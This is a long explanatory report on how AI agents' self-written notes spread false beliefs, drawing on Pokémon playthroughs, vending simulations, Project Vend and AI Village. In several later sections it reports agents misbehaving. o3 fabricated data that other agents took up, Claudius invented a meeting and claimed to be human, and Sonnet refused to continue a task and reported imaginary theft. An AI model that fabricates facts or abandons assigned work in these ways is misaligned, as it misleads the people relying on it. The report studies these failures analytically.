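# Self-reinforcing errors in the notes that AI agents keep for themselves

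## How agents keep notes and how an error in them feeds itself

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* summarizes this as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM means large language model and a tool is anything the model can operate by writing text, such as a web search, a code interpreter, or the buttons of a video game. Some agents now work on one task for hours or weeks. They produce far more text than the model can take in at once, so they write themselves notes to read later.

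Some of those notes are false. A false note can cause one bad decision and no further harm, but it can also feed itself. The agent acts on the note, the action determines what the agent sees next, and the agent records that in new notes. When this loop makes the error more likely to survive or spread, the error is self-reinforcing. This can happen without an attacker, because the agent itself can make the mistake and then produce what looks like confirmation of it.

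### Why an agent needs notes

A model's only input is its context, the text it is given at one moment: its instructions, recent messages, the results of recent actions and any notes the software has loaded. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a maximum. Text that does not fit cannot affect what the model does next.

The model also does not learn from the work as a person would. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same during use. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) presents a formal model of such agents in which, because the weights are constant, an agent can improve from one task to the next only through changes in its stored experience and in how it uses that experience. Anthropic's engineers described the consequence in a post that VentureBeat quoted: "each new session begins with no memory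 of what came before."

Another reason to keep the context short is "context rot", which Anthropic describes as a decline in a model's ability to recall what is in its context as the context grows. The architecture relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and accuracy falls as the number of pairs grows. The newest models are less affected. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test of finding hidden passages in texts of half a million to a million tokens, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures, and finding a passage is easier than weighing up a week of work. The context also still has a maximum length, and the same announcement introduces a note-keeping feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for use when the context fills up.

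At that point, the harness (the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory) determines what happens to old text. The crudest method is to drop the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can hurt performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and remember them. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, the score rose to 38.3%. The two published figures don't show how much each change contributed, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in developers using its settings.

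However, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar gap. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only visible notes of its own choosing, and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. The model and the games were the same, so the 36-point difference comes from what passed from one step to the next.

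### What agents write down

The most common kind of note is a running summary. When the context is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarize the history, then starts a new context with the summary. Developers call this compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction always loses some information. OpenAI acknowledges that it can leave out why a fix failed, which an agent needs to know before trying the fix again.

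Agents also keep goal lists and progress logs. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a directory of files that persists between sessions. Its documentation includes a standing instruction to read the directory before doing anything else, record progress along the way, and assume that the context might be lost at any moment. For software projects, it recommends that the agent create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session, then read both at the start of each later session and update them at the end. The agent should tick off a feature only after testing it from end to end, because in the next session it will assume that a ticked feature works.

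Knowledge files record facts about the agent's surroundings. In Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream of Claude 3.7 playing Pokémon Red, the agent periodically condensed its recent actions and saved the results in files. According to the blogger justismills, when the agent found a town's Pokémon Center (where a player's creatures recover), it might add the coordinates to its file on that town. It also tended to keep files on overall strategy, progress, goals and the exploration of the current area, and it loaded and unloaded them as it moved around. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 were terser. One entry gave the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing.

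Lessons are a more ambitious kind of note. The agent infers a general rule or a diagnosis from one or more trajectories, where a trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, with each action and what the agent observed after it. A lesson might be that an approach fails, that a tool needs a certain setting, or that the agent should search the kitchen first. A 2023 method named Reflexion popularized the practice. After a failure, the agent writes a short post-mortem, and the harness puts it at the top of the next attempt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the programming problems in a standard test set, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. The practice can improve results, so developers have good reason to use it.

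Wang and colleagues strictly separate trajectories from lessons in their account of agent memory. A trajectory records what happened, including any foolish actions and mistaken explanations, so it can be accurate even when the explanations in it are false. A lesson can be wrong even when the record is accurate, because it depends on a judgment about which details mattered and under what conditions the pattern will hold again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that models playing the games readily made observations such as "When I press this button, the object rotates", but went wrong when they inferred what the rotation was for. A single line in a notes file often mixes observation and inference, and nothing in its wording shows where the observation stops. That information is the note's provenance, meaning whether the agent observed the thing, inferred it,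 or copied it from an earlier note.

### The loop

Du writes the cycle of reading, acting and writing as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, perhaps a message or a screen. The retrieval function $R$ selects notes from the store $M_t$ and places them in the context. The model $\pi_\theta$, with its fixed weights $\theta$, combines the input, the selected notes and the current goals $g_t$ to produce an action $a_t$. The environment returns feedback $o_t$ and sometimes a score $r_t$. Then $U$ updates the store, which can mean adding, merging, rewriting or deleting notes. The store appears in both lines. It affects the action, which in turn affects the next version of the store.

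The environment may not correct such an error, because the agent's beliefs influence what it observes. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true state of the environment from the agent's belief state, which is its own picture of that environment. The agent plans its actions from the belief state, and the environment responds according to the true state and those actions. The agent can only correct a false belief through an observation, but it chose the action that led to that observation based on the same belief. The belief state is also an input to the paper's formula for perception, so a false belief can affect how the agent interprets the evidence it does get.

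A self-reinforcing error is a false note that, when used, becomes more likely to survive, or makes the agent more likely to write further false notes, than if the agent had not used it. Many false notes don't meet this definition. An agent that reads "The key is under the mat" will look there, find no key, and have good reason to delete the note. Du's example of a note that does meet it is "API X always returns errors with parameter Y" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). An agent that believes this never makes the call again, so it never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief. Notes that something is absent, impossible or finished are especially prone to this because they give the agent a reason not to check.

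An error can also persist in an old note and spread to new ones. An agent can reuse the old note, or it can act in ways that lead it to write the same mistake again, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction.

### A locked door

Suppose an agent has to find its way out of a building. It sees one room at a time, its context holds only a few turns, and it keeps a notes file. The exit is a locked door on the east side of the first room, painted the same grey as the walls.

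| Turn | What the agent observes | What the agent infers | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It tries to go east and does not move. The east side looks grey. | A wall blocks the way. | "No exit east." |
| 2 | It reads its notes, goes north instead, and finds a key in a storeroom. | The key belongs to a door somewhere other than the east side. | "Found key. Must be for the west wing." |
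| 3 | It tries the key on two doors in the west wing. Neither opens. | The exit lies further west, and the key is no help. | "Key useless. East ruled out, continue west." |
| 4 | It sees nothing new. The context is nearly full, and the harness asks for a summary of the notes. | Since all the notes agree about the east, the search there must have been complete. | "East thoroughly checked. No exit." |

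The mistake at turn 1 is small. Either a locked door or a wall would explain the failed step east, so "wall" is a fair guess. But the agent writes the guess in its file and leaves out the observation. By turn 2, the failed step has begun to drop out of the context, and the agent has only its conclusion to rely on.

The key should have helped, because it is good evidence of a locked door nearby. An agent with an empty notes file might well have gone back to try the first room again. This agent instead interprets the key to fit its existing note, and writes a second falsehood to make the two agree. Its observations of the two doors at turn 3 are accurate and look like progress by elimination, but it was looking in the wrong place because of what it had written earlier.

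At turn 4 the agent doesn't observe the building at all. It reads three notes that agree and treats their agreement as evidence, though they agree because the later ones were based on the first. It tested the east side only once in the whole run, without a key, so the summary's "thoroughly checked" is false. If the summary replaces the older notes, the next session will have nothing to check it against.

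Real agents have done much the same. In the run that justismills followed, Claude recorded that it had cleared a cave it was still stuck in. Google DeepMind used the term "context poisoning" for false statements that spread through its Gemini model's goals and summaries during another Pokémon game.

Some other problems look similar but have different causes. A single hallucination is an error in one piece of generated text, whereas *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) is about a false belief that the agent stores, retrieves, acts on and reinforces over many attempts. An out-of-date note was true when the agent wrote it, but the agent failed to notice that the world had changed. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites a result in which the best models score only about 55% at noticing such changes. A planted memory is false text that an attacker puts into the store. Keeping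 attackers out would prevent this, but no attacker was involved in the case of the agent in the building.

### Where the loop can break

An error of this kind is hard to spot from outside. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that a bad entry, or a bad decision about which entries to keep, produces no visible sign until the agent reads the store and answers wrongly. They add that the wrong answer does not show which step failed. In one of their cases, a small model overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking. The update was well formed, and no error message appeared.

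The agent or its developers could break the loop at four points: writing, reading, acting and reviewing. When writing, the agent in the building could have put down "tried to go east once, could not move, cause unknown", which is true and leaves the question open. When reading, it could have treated "no exit east" as its own earlier guess and trusted it less than something it had seen. When acting, it could have spent one turn trying the key on the east side, which would have settled the question.

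To review its notes before building on them, an agent needs a record other than the notes themselves. Some harnesses now provide one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a session log that sits outside the context and records every event in order, so the agent can fetch and reread the events leading up to a particular moment. In the locked-door run, the agent would find in the log a single failed step to the east, taken before it had the key.

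## Pokémon playthroughs in which the notes went wrong

In 2025, two public experiments showed agents being misled by their own notes. Claude played Pokémon Red, and Gemini played Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical version of the same 1990s game. The player explores towns, roads and caves, catches creatures to use in fights, wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders, and finishes with a series of fights against the strongest opponents. A person can finish in about 25 hours, but the agents needed hundreds. Both projects broadcast the agent's reasoning as it played, so viewers could see a mistake enter the notes and follow what the agent did with it.

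### Claude in Mt. Moon

David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At each step, Claude received a screenshot marked to show where the character could walk, and a few values from the game's memory, such as the character's location and its Pokémon's health. Claude wrote out its reasoning, often several paragraphs, and then either pressed buttons or gave coordinates for the harness software to move the character to. The harness condensed this text at intervals, and Claude kept longer-lived notes in files called the knowledge base. A second instance of Claude critiqued the play and helped maintain the knowledge base. Hershey kept the harness simple because he wanted to see what the model could do with ordinary tools.

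The first long run ended in Cerulean City, where the player can't move on until they visit a character named Bill, who lives outside the city. Claude didn't visit him and repeatedly searched the city's southern wall for an exit. According to one viewer, its knowledge base by then was almost entirely false about how far it had come and how to get further. The stream's administrator held a poll on whether to reset the game, and Claude later started again with a revised harness.

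The false entries in the knowledge base gave Claude a reason to keep looking where it already was. It is hard to say how much they contributed to Claude overlooking Bill, since a player without notes can also miss him.

The next run produced a clearer case. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross a cave called Mt. Moon, and all of Claude's creatures fainted partway through it. When this happens, the game returns the player to the last Pokémon Center they visited, which was on the near side of the cave. Claude concluded that it was on the far side. justismills could see no reason for the belief, though the game's place names may have encouraged it, because the roads before and after the cave are both called Route 4.

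Claude added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. It then looked around the Pokémon Center for the path to Cerulean, bumped into walls for a while, and wandered back into the cave. Since its notes listed the cave as cleared, Claude inferred that it had gone backwards. The only way it knew to get back to the Center was to let all its Pokémon faint again. It wrote this plan in a file named "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", then relied on that file and neglected all the others. By the time justismills described the run, Claude had deliberately lost its entire party at least eight times in a row.

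Eight repetitions did not correct the error because each one appeared to succeed. Claude expected to wake up at the Center, and it did. But it would have woken up there whichever side of the cave the Center was on, so this was no evidence that Claude had the side right. The missing path was evidence that it had the side wrong, but Claude regarded its route to Cerulean as "confirmed", so it kept searching for the path and did not question the route. By fainting, Claude also lost its best chance to discover the error, which was to reach the exit. One viewer reported that it fainted on purpose even when it had made substantial progress towards the exit.

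At first the critic made things worse by telling Claude that it had beaten Mt. Moon and could go straight to Cerulean. False assurance of this kind is a risk with any critic that runs on the same model as the agent. Later the critic detected that Claude was stuck in a loop, and Claude finally went through the cave.

Even with the false note, Claude spent less time around Mt. Moon in this run (about 69 hours) than in the earlier run, which had no blackout strategy (about 78 hours). justismills suggests that the revised memory and navigation tools made Claude's exploration somewhat more efficient but also gave it a new way to get stuck. The difference could also be luck, since Claude crossed Mt. Moon only once under each version of the harness.

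Accurate notes can also trap an agent. One viewer noticed that Claude was drawn to places its notes mentioned often. On one floor of Mt. Moon, it reached a ladder it had rarely seen, then decided to run back and check another it had seen hundreds of times. Exploring a maze usually means favoring the less familiar places. The notes presumably mentioned the familiar ladder so often because Claude kept going back and writing about it again.

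The same viewer also saw Claude ignore its notes. Claude had written that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" that an eastern barrier had no passages, but it tried again whenever the barrier came into view. Here Claude paid too little attention to its notes, so misplaced trust in them cannot explain all of the wandering.

### Gemini and the search for tea

Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in March 2025. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the project. Gemini 2.5 Pro first finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours, while Zhang was still developing the harness. He made no changes to the harness during the second run, which took 406.5 hours.

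Zhang gave Gemini more help than Claude had. His harness read the map from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text, showing only the tiles the character had explored, with each tile's type and how often the character had visited it. Because the harness kept this record, Gemini did not have to write down where it had been, and its false beliefs could not change the record. Two more instances of Gemini, with specialized prompts, planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles.

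Gemini wrote the rest of its memory. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the list of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it had the summaries compressed again. Gemini also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with goals for exploration, preparation, team composition and contingency plans. Every 25 turns, an instance named Guidance Gemini read the same context, criticized the play and tried to point out hallucinations.

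The best-known error concerns a thirsty guard who blocks the player's way. In Pokémon Blue, the player gets past him by giving him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants tea, an item that does not exist in Blue. Gemini confused the versions and at several points became convinced that it needed the tea. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model spent "many, many hours" looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

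The tea was one of several such fixations, which the report attributes to both Gemini's goal-setting and Guidance Gemini. The worst cases are what it calls context poisoning, where misinformation has spread through the goals and summaries. In one example, Gemini planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move. It also came up with its own version of the blackout strategy, which costs the player half their money each time. These errors could take "a very long time to undo".

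The harness may explain this. If Gemini drops "find the tea" from its goals, its summary may still record that a search for tea is under way. The next time Gemini compresses its summaries, it can copy the search into the new version, and the goal can then return. Guidance Gemini would have trouble correcting this because it reads the same context. This sequence is an inference from the harness's design, since *Gemini 2.5* does not include the successive goals and summaries.

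*Research Notes*, a developer's account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, describes an aid the developer added that often got the model out of a loop but occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and repeated it. The developer thought the aid helped more than it hurt.

Some of Gemini's looping may have occurred without a false note. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. *Gemini 2.5* calls this observation anecdotal and considers context poisoning closely related to it. Both problems look the same from outside, because the agent keeps doing something that does not work.

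For the second run, Zhang told the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events and where to find items and creatures. This instruction targeted the source of the tea error but didn't change the system of goals and summaries. It seems to have worked in part, because Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games. It may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge at a few critical points. The second run also used a newer version of the model and began with a finished harness, so nobody can tell how much of the time saved came from the instruction.

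Zhang also intervened during the first run. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page about the project, he writes that his changes were meant to improve the model's general reasoning and never gave hints for particular areas. One observer's description suggests that the two were hard to tell apart, since by the end the prompt included advice such as using Surf, the move for crossing water, when a long route has water in the middle.

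### Later models

By 2026, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all finished a Pokémon game. GPT-5 took 6,470 steps, which is hard to compare with the other models' counts because each project defines a step differently.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini models went on to beat two harder games: Yellow Legacy, a modified version of the original, on hard mode in August 2025, and Pokémon Crystal in November. For these runs, Zhang used general tools in place of the specialists he had written. The model could now edit a notepad, run code and define its own helper agents, so its store came to hold programs and instructions as well as facts. Some of what it wrote was very good. For example, it wrote a truth table in its notepad to solve a puzzle with several switches in Crystal.

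During Yellow Legacy, the model kept revising the same small group of navigation and battle tools and never settled on a final version. Karten and colleagues count these edits, and they cite the completed games as evidence of the quality of what the model wrote. But completing a game is weak evidence that any particular note was true. Gemini also completed Pokémon Blue, even though it spent many hours looking for the tea.

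The choice of model matters. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* describes a race in Pokémon Crystal between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro earned all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four.

Claude took longer to finish Pokémon Red, which Opus 4.7 completed more than a year after the first stream. By then, according to the blogger qingze in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic had removed the critic and some of the visual hints, and had added tools for zooming in on parts of the screen and saving screenshots as a visual reference. If Claude wrongly writes "this is a door" in its notes, it later has only that conclusion to read, but a saved screenshot lets it look again at what was on the screen.

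The runs in between had many of the same problems. One version of Claude mistook a pair of tables for elevator doors and announced that it had found the elevator. Another spent four days trying to cut through the roof of a gym. In Mt. Moon, one kept using Dig, which took it back to the entrance. When a blogger asked Opus 4.7 about these failures, it replied that the common theme was Claude writing down a false belief and then acting as though it were true. That is plausible, but Opus 4.7 doesn't remember the earlier runs and was interpreting other people's accounts of them.

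qingze summarizes a comparison Anthropic published of notes from two of its models. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 was stuck in the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories, including a file of lessons from its own failures. The model with better notes also played better, but a stronger model would probably do both, so the comparison can't show that the notes caused the progress.

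In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed using only screenshots. The company did not publish the harness, step count or cost, so qingze built a harness of about 800 lines to test the claim. At each turn, the model received one screenshot and its notes. Every 20 turns, it summarized the recent history, and the harness discarded the original. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and qingze stopped the run at 2,000 turns.

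Some of Fable 5's notes worked as intended. Early on, it bumped into a ledge, found a gap further along, and wrote down that the player can cross ledges only downward. It never got stuck at a ledge again, but it did go back to test walls it should have remembered.

The harness included a rule that the notes were past guesses and that the model should treat any note about being stuck as a hypothesis to re-test. qingze added this rule after a failed run with a small model running locally. That model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then relied on the note over the screen for the remaining 1,800-plus turns, until qingze abandoned the run.

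In this very simple self-reinforcing error, a single false sentence reappeared at every turn and discouraged the one action that would have disproved it. But qingze did not rerun the small model without the sentence, and a model that weak might have got stuck anyway. Fable 5 succeeded under the new rule, but it is a far stronger model, so its success is weak evidence that the rule helped.

### Poor vision and prior knowledge

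Some of the errors blamed on the notes may have had other causes. The models had trouble seeing the game, and they had learned a great deal about it in training. Poor vision or prior knowledge could each mislead an agent even without a notes file.

Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, says the first challenge is understanding the screen ("What do these pixels mean?"). *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, a comparison of the two harnesses, also finds that both models read Pokémon screens poorly, and that Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text map to compensate. Bad vision produces false notes, as with the tables that looked like an elevator. It also makes those notes harder to correct, because an agent that cannot recognize a door will have difficulty fixing a note that calls it a wall.

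But Gemini's errors are hard to explain this way. Zhang once removed all images from Gemini's context for part of the game, and it played roughly as well as before. Gemini was already getting most of what it needed from the text, and it still looked for tea. In Mt. Moon, Claude also received its location as text. The location was accurate, but Claude drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Some of the wandering comes from a related problem, which is that most models struggle to use even an accurate map and so get lost whatever their notes contain. *Research Notes* describes an attempt to get models to draw up a navigation map from text maps and screenshots. Hardly any of them could do it, even when the screenshot was replaced with an exact map of obstacles from the game's memory.

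Prior knowledge is a better explanation for the mistaken belief about the tea, which plainly came from training. The belief might have persisted without the notes, because a model that confuses two versions of a game could make the same mistake each time it sees the guard. A developer could test this by deleting every mention of tea from the goals and summaries and checking whether the search resumed. *Gemini 2.5* does not report such a test.

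Training explains the other two errors much less well, because they were beliefs about the run in progress that the agents formed during play. A model can learn from a walkthrough what Mt. Moon looks like, but Claude could not have learned from one that it had already crossed the cave in this run. The small model likewise could not have learned from its training data that all its movements were failing.

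Prior knowledge also often helps, which makes it harder to tell apart from real observation. qingze read Fable 5's reasoning and found that the model had noted which creature its rival would choose before the rival chose it. It had also written down the details of an errand 141 turns before it received the parcel involved. The prompt had told it to trust only the screen and its notes, but once it wrote a recollection in its notes, it was allowed to trust that too. The entries were correct because the game followed the version the model remembered. Gemini did much the same thing in Pokémon Blue, which led to its mistake about the tea.

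ARC Prize found that models also formed wrong theories when playing ARC-AGI-3, which uses newer games without a familiar story. Those theories can't have come from a walkthrough, although they may have come from general expectations about how games work.

Agents also get stuck for reasons unrelated to errors in their notes. When its Pokémon were weak, Gemini repeated in its reasoning that it had to heal them at once, and for stretches it stopped using its route planner. It also struggled with mazes where the exit seemed close but could only be reached by a detour. On one road, it spent four hours in a spot it could not walk out of because the harness pressed buttons too slowly, and it escaped by flying to another town. Someone who knew only how many hours Gemini had lost might wrongly blame context poisoning.

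This evidence suggests that many of the false beliefs began with poor vision and prior knowledge. The notes mattered more in prolonging those beliefs, particularly in Mt. Moon and in the small model's run, where the agent kept acting on a written claim even though events in the game gave reason to doubt it.

### Runs with and without a self-edited store

A single public run can show that such a loop can happen, because viewers can follow the false note, the action based on it, and the agent's interpretation of the result. It can't show how often this happens, since viewers remember and retell the most absurd failures, and nobody has counted the false notes that Claude or Gemini corrected. Measuring the effect of an error would also take a comparison run with the same model and harness but without the false note. The developers of these streams were trying to finish a game, so they changed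 models, prompts and tools as they went.

Karten and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They ran three Gemini 3 models of different strengths on Pokémon Emerald, with at least three runs per condition. The minimal harness supplied the screen, a text map and buttons, but no stored memory. Continual Harness started from the same point but added the Refiner, the same model with a different job. At regular intervals, the Refiner checked the recent trajectory for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or making no progress on a goal. It then edited the agent's prompt, helper agents, programs and notes while the game continued.

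| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting from an earlier run's harness |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13%, at a similar or higher cost |

The strongest model reached nearly all of the 31 milestones without a store, and with one it made the same progress for about 40% less money. Flash gained little, and its results varied widely from run to run. Flash-Lite did worse in every version that included the store. Karten and colleagues conclude that the harness helps only models that can use its components properly.

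Flash-Lite's result is consistent with a weak model filling its store with errors and then following them, as qingze's small model did. But the Refiner could change four things at once, so a faulty program or a badly rewritten prompt could have hurt performance as easily as a false note.

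## Wrong notes in simulated businesses, office tasks and production systems

Agents outside games also hold on to false beliefs for days, though their notes are not always the cause. In 2023, hobbyists ran AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own subtasks and store the results, and many saw it repeat the same few steps without finishing anything. Forgetting a step can cause such a loop as easily as recording one wrongly.

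Later projects published more of what their agents wrote and did, so outsiders can often tell where a false belief was stored. In a simulated vending business, it was mostly in the agent's recent messages. In AI Village, where agents do office work on their own computers, it was also in the notes, which makes AI Village the closest match to the Pokémon runs.

### Deliveries that had not arrived

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether a language model agent stays coherent over long periods while running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and orders stock from wholesalers by email. It directs a second model, the sub-agent, which fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash.

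The harness shows the agent only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, it offers three places to keep notes: a scratchpad, a store of entries filed under names, and a database that the agent can search by meaning. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually because the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only needed to wait or check the inventory again.

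In its shortest run, Sonnet searched for a support team that didn't exist. It also believed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It then sent a notice that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but Sonnet treated the charges as theft and reported them to the FBI. Whenever the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no business left to run.

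This has the main features of a self-reinforcing error. Sonnet announced the closure itself, then used the closure to explain away the evidence against it. But its notes probably played no part. Backlund and Petersson found that Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day and never read one. At each step it did see its recent history, which filled up with its own closure notices and refusals.

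The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, probably also went wrong because of its recent history. After a similar mix-up over a delivery, the model began writing sentences such as "I'll now advance the simulation" instead of calling the tool that would do so. It continued for about 1,300 messages, and its context accumulated many examples of the wrong format for it to copy.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, although the goods were in its inventory the whole time.

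Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had declared its business a failure, later recovered. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the email had arrived after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales. The agent corrected its error using the email's date, which it had not written itself.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the collapses began when the context filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the context reached its limit. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context was full, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its context was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that the length of the input cannot be the whole explanation.

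That seems right, but nine averages are weak evidence for a stronger claim. Old messages also start to drop out once the context is full, and losing one might not affect the agent until weeks later. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, a context limit of 60,000 tokens gave worse results than one of 10,000, and the model used its note-keeping tools about equally often at both limits.

According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, Andon Labs has since extended the task with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* also warns that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model could finish the year with a large balance and a scratchpad full of mistakes, especially if, like Sonnet, it never read the scratchpad.

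### A meeting that never took place

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with a real shop. Willison's *Project Vend* describes how they connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and named the agent Claudius. Claudius had a notes tool, web search, and access to the company's Slack, where it could talk to customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

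On March 31, 2025, according to The Decoder, Claudius described a business deal with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to change suppliers. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team.

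After Claudius realized that it was April 1, its internal notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, according to Inc.'s *That time AI ran a passive income small business*. Claudius gave this explanation to its puzzled colleagues, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

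A false note can improve an agent's behavior. Claudius could have written that it had been wrong and did not know why. Instead it invented a meeting that explained the mistake, and this story at least included the fact that Claudius was an AI. The published accounts give no sign that notes had kept the original confusion going. The invented meeting could still have caused trouble later, because Claudius now had a record of Anthropic's staff secretly altering it for fun. Anyone who checked only whether the shop was running normally would have had no reason to delete that record.

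### The 93-person contact list

The charity AI Digest runs AI Village, where agents from several companies each have a computer and an internet connection, share a group chat, and work for days or weeks on goals such as raising money for charity. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the harness prompts each agent after every 40 actions or so to write down everything worth remembering. The agent adds this entry to the end of its existing notes and starts a new session with them. When the notes get too long, the agent rewrites them more briefly.

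In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 was in charge of finding a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 made up a budget, a phone and, later, a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the list and made an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". A file with the right name now existed, which may have made it look as though its contents had gone missing.

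All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list. Several people told them it had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

AI Digest says this happened because o3 invented more than the other agents, who tended to believe it and write its inventions into their memory. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list, and blames the agents' readiness to agree with one another. Tekofsky also reports that o3 habitually made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, then forgot it was fake. A label such as "placeholder" in the original entry might have prevented that.

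The group chat spread the error between agents, and each agent's notes carried it into the next session. The two effects are hard to separate, because an agent that left the list out of its notes would soon have read about it again in the chat, and one that ignored the chat would still have had its notes.

The agents also came to believe that their sign-up form had received responses and lost them. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes a staff member's message telling them that this was false. He thought that one of them had hallucinated the responses and "then you all recorded it to your memory." Three days later, Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups, according to the machine-written summary on the same page. The event drew 23 people.

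AI Digest removed o3 from the Village after months of this. Tekofsky had not seen the same habit in GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and found that agents in late 2025 were generally more truthful than those from the spring.

### Mistakes recorded as bugs

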